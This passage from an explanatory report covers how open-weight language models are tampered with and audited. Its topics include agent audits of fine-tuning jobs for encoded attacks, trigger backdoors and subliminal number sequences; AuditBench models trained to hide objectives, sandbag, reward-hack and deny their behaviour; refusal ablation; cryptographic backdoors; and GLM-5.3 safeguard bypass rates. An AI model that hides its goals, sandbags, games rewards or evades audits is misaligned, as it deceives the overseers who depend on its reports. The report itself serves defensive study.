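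- one that tied this misbehaviour to a trigger phrase
- one that used number sequences from a misbehaving model, which can pass on its tendencies even though the numbers look meaningless

In most of the attack datasets, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples. The five harmless jobs used ordinary instructions, answers rated for helpfulness, text on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that reached the threshold at each rate of false alarms the company might tolerate.

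| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Querying and reading | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Querying, reading and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with a summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

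The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at 1% false alarms, but it is fragile. With 100 harmless audits, 1% is a single false alarm. If the company had raised the threshold enough to exclude it, detection would have fallen to 6.2%. Without the ability to run code, detection at 1% false alarms was only 4.2%, a drop too large to attribute to that tool alone. The 45.3% detection rate with no false alarms looks steadier, but zero false alarms in 100 audits is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, and those audits covered only five models.

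The agent caught every attack at least once. It worked out the codes from the training examples, wrote harmful requests in them and decoded the replies. It caught the number sequences least often, and often did so because it had mistaken the wording of the prompts for a jailbreak. Some of its false alarms were reasonable. For instance, the model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and a company that also wants to catch accidental tampering would count flagging it as a success.

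Malicious jobs are probably rare, which makes even a 1% false-alarm rate costly. Suppose a service runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

$$\frac{0.562\times 100}{0.562\times 100+0.01\times 99{,}900}=\frac{56}{56+999}\approx 5\%$$

Of every 20 flagged customers, 19 have done nothing wrong, and 44 attacks get through. If one job in 100 were malicious, 36% of flagged jobs would be malicious. At these rates, a flag justifies having a person review the job but is a poor reason to block it automatically. Attackers can also retry, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of detection, an attacker with three attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Banning an account after its first flag would prevent such retries, but most of the banned customers would be innocent.

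Running several audits on each fine-tuning job catches more attacks. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job by querying and reading. Another agent then took their findings, investigated further and set the final score. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent using the same tools. A single audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job $120, so ten or so audits would add around a tenth to the price. Later models may detect more, since the ability to learn a code from a few examples was fairly new in 2025. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, but any company that trains models for customers could run such audits.

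### Looking for a behaviour nobody has described

An auditor without the training data has much less evidence to work with. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

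Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game with models trained to hide their abilities. The auditors could not identify those models through queries alone. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing, so it did not reliably distinguish the two. Such games test auditors under realistic conditions, but they can't produce a detection rate. This one had ten models and one team of auditors, and a team can't repeat a blind audit once it knows the answer. Taylor and colleagues add that methods that work once researchers know which models are hiding something might not have worked blind.

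Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

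With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools also needed no view of the model's internals. In these, a helper model writes many varied prompts for an unusual format, such as plain text for the model to continue, and the agent reads all the results. Success rates with the three tools of this type were 52 to 58%. Tools that use the model's activations did worse:

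| Interpretability tool | What the agent receives | Effect on its success |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Another model's description of the activations in words | Better than conversation alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards confession | Answers given while the tool shifts the activations | Better on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations split into features that people can interpret | Little benefit |
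| Logit lens | The words that a middle layer already favours | Little benefit |
| Steering towards honesty | Answers given while the tool shifts the activations | Harmful: 22.3% success overall |

On average, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They lowered success by three to four points on models with the stronger training. No tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models to audit, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

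A tool can find the right clue without helping the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. In other cases, the tools helped a lot. For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either of two prompting tools.

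These results depend partly on the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger agent might make better use of the same clues, so the ranking reflects how easy the tools are to use more than how much information they provide.

### Traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations

None of the tools in that table compares the altered model with its original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this comparison can reveal a great deal. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

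$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation in the middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. This average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning affects a model even on unrelated inputs. The researchers found the words the average most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. For one model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

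An agent based on GPT-5 received these results for 33 fine-tuned models and could put five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The rates for specific details were 30% with the results and 1% without them. The method also worked on a sample of models when the researchers replaced the original with the version from before chat training, so an auditor may not need the exact model that was fine-tuned.

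The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, the model can do slightly better by keeping that theme active all the time. The researchers found little or no trace after broad training, such as the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. A readable trace is therefore good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but its absence doesn't show that a model is unaltered. AuditBench's models were also narrowly fine-tuned, so they may be easier to audit than models with a more varied training history.

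*Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens, and collects the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. Goel, Kim and colleagues (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, 2025) train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. So far they have shown this for hidden behaviours and newly learned knowledge.

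Messenger looks specifically for missing safety training. The method runs 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests through a model and measures how far apart their activations lie:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

The two $\mu$ are the groups' average positions along the direction between them, which is much like the refusal direction, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. The method reports a problem if the separation is below 3.5. If the original model is available, the method also compares the two models, and counts a similarity below 0.8 between their directions, or a change of more than 20% in the separation, as a sign of alteration.

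| Model | Separation | Similarity to the original's direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B chat model | 5.67 | – | 57% |
| The same after refusal ablation | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| The same after fine-tuning against refusals | 5.45 | little changed | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | 4.66 | – | 5% |
| The same after refusal ablation | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |

Separation alone correctly classified 10 of 14 models when Messenger set the thresholds without using the model under test. It missed the ablated Gemma. Messenger says the comparison with the original catches this model because the similarity falls to 0.70 in some layers. But at the layer the method would choose, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation changes by 15%, so the model would pass on both counts. Both checks miss the fine-tuned Llama. None of the 14 models was a harmless fine-tune of a chat model,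 so the comparison's false-alarm rate on such models is unknown.

Sending a model harmful requests is a simpler way to check whether it still refuses than examining its activations. Twenty such requests were enough to tell the two Gemma models apart. Activations are more useful for detecting changes that ordinary requests don't reveal.

### Backdoors that an audit cannot find

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on every test the bank runs, but the firm can sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

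Their first proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The firm can build a version of any model that answers differently from the original only when the input carries a valid signature. To find one input on which the two versions differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. An auditor limited to queries would therefore find nothing, even with the original for comparison. These backdoors can also survive further training.

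A separate proof covers an auditor who can read the weights, but only for two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. In this proof, the firm runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. To tell the altered model from an unaltered one, an auditor with the weights and the training data would still have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this for large language models, but their result means that full access doesn't guarantee detection in general. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model is unaltered just because they found nothing wrong with it.

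An attacker who can only supply training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns from examples labelled as trigger or non-trigger. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognize the trigger from a given number of these examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and recognize it about as well. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. The proof assumes limits on how the attacker chooses the examples, and it applies to working out a trigger, not to noticing that a model has one. A fine-tuning company can use the result more easily than most defenders because it already has the customer's examples.

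Checks that compare a model with its original can also fail because many of them assume that whoever altered the model did not try to hide the change.

A buyer could ask the developer for proof of how it trained the model, instead of inspecting the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this, provided that the proof also covers the random numbers used in training. Casper and colleagues (2026) report that such proofs still require far too much computation for models with billions of weights.

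### Tracing which model another derives from

An auditor who finds an unfamiliar model online may not know which original to compare it with. Provenance methods try to identify the original. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which a developer wants to know whether another service runs a modified copy of its model. The developer has full access to its own model but can only send prompts to the other service.

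Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 fixed questions and record the words that its late layers favour. They then compare two models by the overlap between their sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one model favours "cat", "dog", "cow" and "horse" and the other "cat", "dog", "sheep" and "goat", they share two words out of six, so the overlap is 0.33. Models with no known relationship scored 0.22 on average, and models fine-tuned from the same original scored 0.39. However, models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48. A high overlap can therefore come from shared data and doesn't prove that one model derives from another.

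Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the original version of each of five models that a developer had further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The correct original was always among the top two candidates but ranked first only once, for an average rank of 1.8. An investigator could use these results to make a short list, but they are too weak to support an accusation.

Tests of such methods mostly use models whose origins are public. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes its correct answers from upload pages that name the original model, and its test cases include models fine-tuned several times in succession. *Stemma* (2026) adds a harder test using unrelated models with similar designs and training recipes. Neither kind of test shows how well the methods work when an uploader conceals a model's origin, which Casper and colleagues list among the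 unsolved problems. Merged models, which have several parents, are another unsolved problem. Mapping how all the models on a hosting platform are related would also take millions of pairwise comparisons.

Developers can put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, into a model before release. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that existing watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or merging. None of the developer reports they examined mentions provenance methods such as watermarking.

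Knowing which original a model came from doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, since a harmless translation model and a copy with its refusals removed can come from the same original, but it does tell the auditor which original to compare it with. If the comparison raises suspicion, a company that offers fine-tuning can refuse to deploy the model, and a hosting platform can investigate the upload. An audit doesn't make the safeguard harder to remove, and it makes no difference to someone who downloads a model and alters it at home, because that person never has to submit the result to anyone.

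## Tampered models in use and how developers respond

People who remove a model's safeguards at home often publish the result. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted 6,500 altered models on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models, and many are still there. Someone who wants a chatbot without refusals can evidently download one without any skill in tampering, but the count doesn't measure how much harm has followed. Evidence of harm is more limited, and it is stronger for image models than for language models.

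### Altered copies on a public platform

The count is rough because it relies on labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", which uploaders choose themselves. It misses altered models without such a label and may count the same model several times in different file formats. Labelled models can also still refuse some requests. One uploader reports that an altered copy of GLM-5.3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Other copies refuse almost none, such as one public copy that Young tested, which refused only 0.7%.

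Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model that answers any question but has no particular purpose. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed explicitly for offensive hacking. It left up several "unrestricted" models from the same uploader, including another GLM-5.3, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why. A different uploader advertises a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for attacks and claims to have tested its ability to produce working ransomware. If the company decides which models to remove based on how uploaders describe them, uploaders can avoid removal by changing the description.

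Files that one platform removes can also reappear on another. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users moved more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another sharing site, had banned them. Removal may still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from offering the finished models to everyone.

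### Evidence of misuse

The clearest harm comes from image models. People used the models that 404 Media found to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. These images are harmful in themselves, whereas a language model's answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it, which makes the model's contribution harder to trace.

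For language models, the evidence is mostly about intentions and abilities. Casper and colleagues mention open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and some uploaders on Hugging Face market their copies for attacks. These examples are evidence of the makers' intentions, but they don't show how anyone used the models.

Even a confirmed attack using an open model would not show how much tampering contributed, because the attacker may have removed the model's refusals, found a jailbreak, or picked a model that rarely refused.

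Tampered models also have legitimate users. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But the share of legitimate users is very hard to check, because neither the original developer nor the person who altered the model can observe what happens on other people's computers.

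### The release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of what a cautious release can achieve, because its developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, publicly expressed concern about misuse and delayed publication. Z.AI had released the weights of the previous version, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and that its safeguards let it help develop exploits.

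On August 14, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments in the meantime. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, which is a lot to repair in two weeks.

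Z.AI says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected, although Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on finding vulnerabilities. In the company's own tests, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the score for finding known flaws rose from 77.2 to 84.5, and the score on one test of exploiting them rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

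Both versions share a base model, so all of this improvement came from later training. Other people with enough computing power and expertise might have achieved a similar improvement, since anyone could download GLM-5.2. This gives developers a practical reason to test how much a model can improve with further training before they release it.

Z.AI published the weights on August 28. Three days later, a start-up launched a version with the refusals removed, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported on September 3. The start-up had used the permanent form of refusal ablation. It advertised the version for uses including offensive hacking and security testing, but still blocked text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

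Whatever Z.AI strengthened during the two weeks, it did not make refusal hard to remove. Hardware and the licence also turned out to be weak obstacles. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary computer, but customers of a company that hosts the model don't need that hardware themselves. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service. A start-up's revenue would almost certainly be below that threshold.

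Several outside groups then tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had already found GLM-5.2's safeguards inadequate. Stokel-Walker reports from the same research that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its restrictions.

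Attackers could often get what they wanted by prompting, so tampering made less difference here than it would with a well-guarded model. Making weak safeguards harder to remove helps a developer little unless they also become harder to bypass by prompting.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30. The institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

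### What developers test, and what Z.AI now recommends

OpenAI published a detailed account of how it attacked gpt-oss before release. Developers often disclose much less. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare data filtering between models because model cards, the documents published with a model, often omit how much data the developers removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. Without these details, outsiders can test the finished weights but can't easily tell which precaution worked.

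In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published recommendations for developers, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only models whose abilities approach the frontier in areas such as hacking and biology. Concordia AI and Z.AI think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. They would also measure that capability as the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning, even if the released model refuses harmful requests.

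Concordia AI and Z.AI's reasoning about attackers resembles what happened to GLM-5.3. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A release reaches all of them at once. Most people couldn't strip the safeguards themselves, but one professional team can do it and pass the result to ordinary users. Elsewhere they argue that the largest models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power, though this is less reassuring when a company will sell access to an altered copy.

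They want developers to test models before release by simulating every practical kind of tampering, including fine-tuning, weight edits, activation steering, merging with other models and compression. Auditors should have full access to the weights and internal states. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. Developers should also retest whenever they materially change the training data, the post-training, the tools the model can use or how they release it.

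The results then place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or restrict access to vetted users or the developer's own servers |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a defined limit in an area such as hacking or biology | Suspend or postpone release |

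The condition for the green zone is demanding because attackers can remove most safeguards cheaply, so a developer effectively has to ask whether the model would be acceptable if it never refused anything. This seems the right question, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower the capability limit should be for open weights. Developers are supposed to weigh the setting where people will use the model, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and society's capacity to withstand the harm, then reach a "holistic judgment". Two companies could therefore classify the same model differently and both claim to have followed the advice.

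The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But its rules, which came later, reserve unrestricted publication for the green zone, so Z.AI would have had to judge GLM-5.3 acceptable even without refusals. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions.

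Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that no one can promise much about safeguards after a model is released. They cite Qi and colleagues' work on how easily safeguards can be removed and how weak the tests of their durability are, and they recommend that developers report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also think model-sharing platforms should take over some of the work of checking users and monitoring use, because the developer no longer can.

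### What official bodies require or advise

According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, describes tamper-resistant training methods as promising but so far hard to make robust. It also recommends giving auditors full access before release and releasing models gradually to larger groups. The review allows that the benefits of openness could outweigh the added risk, and it treats responsibility for harm from a modified model as unsettled.

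The European Union comes closest to binding rules. Under the Code of Practice for its AI Act, as Concordia AI and Z.AI describe it, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, test them with attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the models under an open licence. None of these duties sets a minimum level of tamper resistance. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Refusal ablation barely affects generality or capabilities, so whether it counts would depend on how regulators judge its effect on systemic risk.

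In the United States, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August 2026 under which major developers have new models checked before public release. 商傳媒 reports that the framework does not cover open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model. CAISI does test open-weight models, but it completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model's release and published its GLM-5.3 assessment 20 days after the weights came out. Such tests come too late to affect the release, but they can warn defenders and inform later decisions.

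China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. People who download a model to misuse it are unlikely to follow those prohibitions.

### The case for open weights

Researchers learned much of what they know about tampering from open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models that anyone can download, and Qi and colleagues could show the weaknesses of TAR because its developers had released the defended models. Users of a closed model mostly have to rely on the company's account of what is inside it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute all tested GLM-5.3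 within nine weeks of its release, and some of their findings were unwelcome to its developer.

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it to its systems and search confidential code for flaws without sending that code to an outside company. It also doesn't depend on a provider whose filters may misclassify security work as an attack. Concordia AI and Z.AI add that open weights make it easier to serve languages and professions that large companies neglect, and that they spread control over AI beyond a few firms and countries.

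Supporters then argue that a release often adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what would have happened without it. If people can already do the same things easily with existing models, withholding one more deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody. OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it decided that gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open-weight models.

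For an attacker who needs a model that won't refuse, the risk GLM-5.3 added is better judged against GLM-5.2, which was already available for download, than against closed models, which the attacker can't use freely if their safeguards hold. GLM-5.3 was modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding known flaws and scored more than twice as high on a test of exploiting them. It might seem to add little when compared with the leading closed models because, according to Z.AI's figures, it was only slightly better at finding known flaws and was worse at exploiting them. Test scores don't convert directly into damage, but the gains over GLM-5.2 make it hard to say that GLM-5.3 added no risk.

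The comparison also changes with every release. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro was available, removing every copy of GLM-5.3 would have protected people less than in September, and the next developer can compare its model with both. If each of seven releases raises the risk by only 10%, the total risk nearly doubles ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$). Wallace and colleagues warned about this accumulation of small steps, and Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

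### How much time a delay buys

Developers can't recall a model after releasing it, so a developer who is unsure can only delay the release. How much the delay helps depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in hacking ability to a closed model from February 2026 and in overall ability to one from December 2025. This implies gaps of about four months for hacking and six months overall. Casper and colleagues had cited estimates of 6 to 12 months for general capabilities.

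Even a few months' head start can help defenders. About five months before its report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.AI's two-week restriction added little to that head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

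A staged release lets a developer observe unexpected uses while it can still change the safeguards or cancel publication, but it does not make the weights more resistant to tampering once they are released. An article in Lawfare concludes that dangerous models cannot be kept away from bad actors, and that governments should concentrate on tightening cybersecurity in public and private systems. However, better cybersecurity would not help against biological misuse, for which there is no equivalent of a software update.

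Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose work laid the foundation for refusal ablation, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" and favours research into ways of customizing a model without removing all its safeguards. This could give a security researcher a model that discusses exploits but still refuses to help with a biological weapon. With open weights, the remaining refusals would have to survive the customization, but in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, even fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals.
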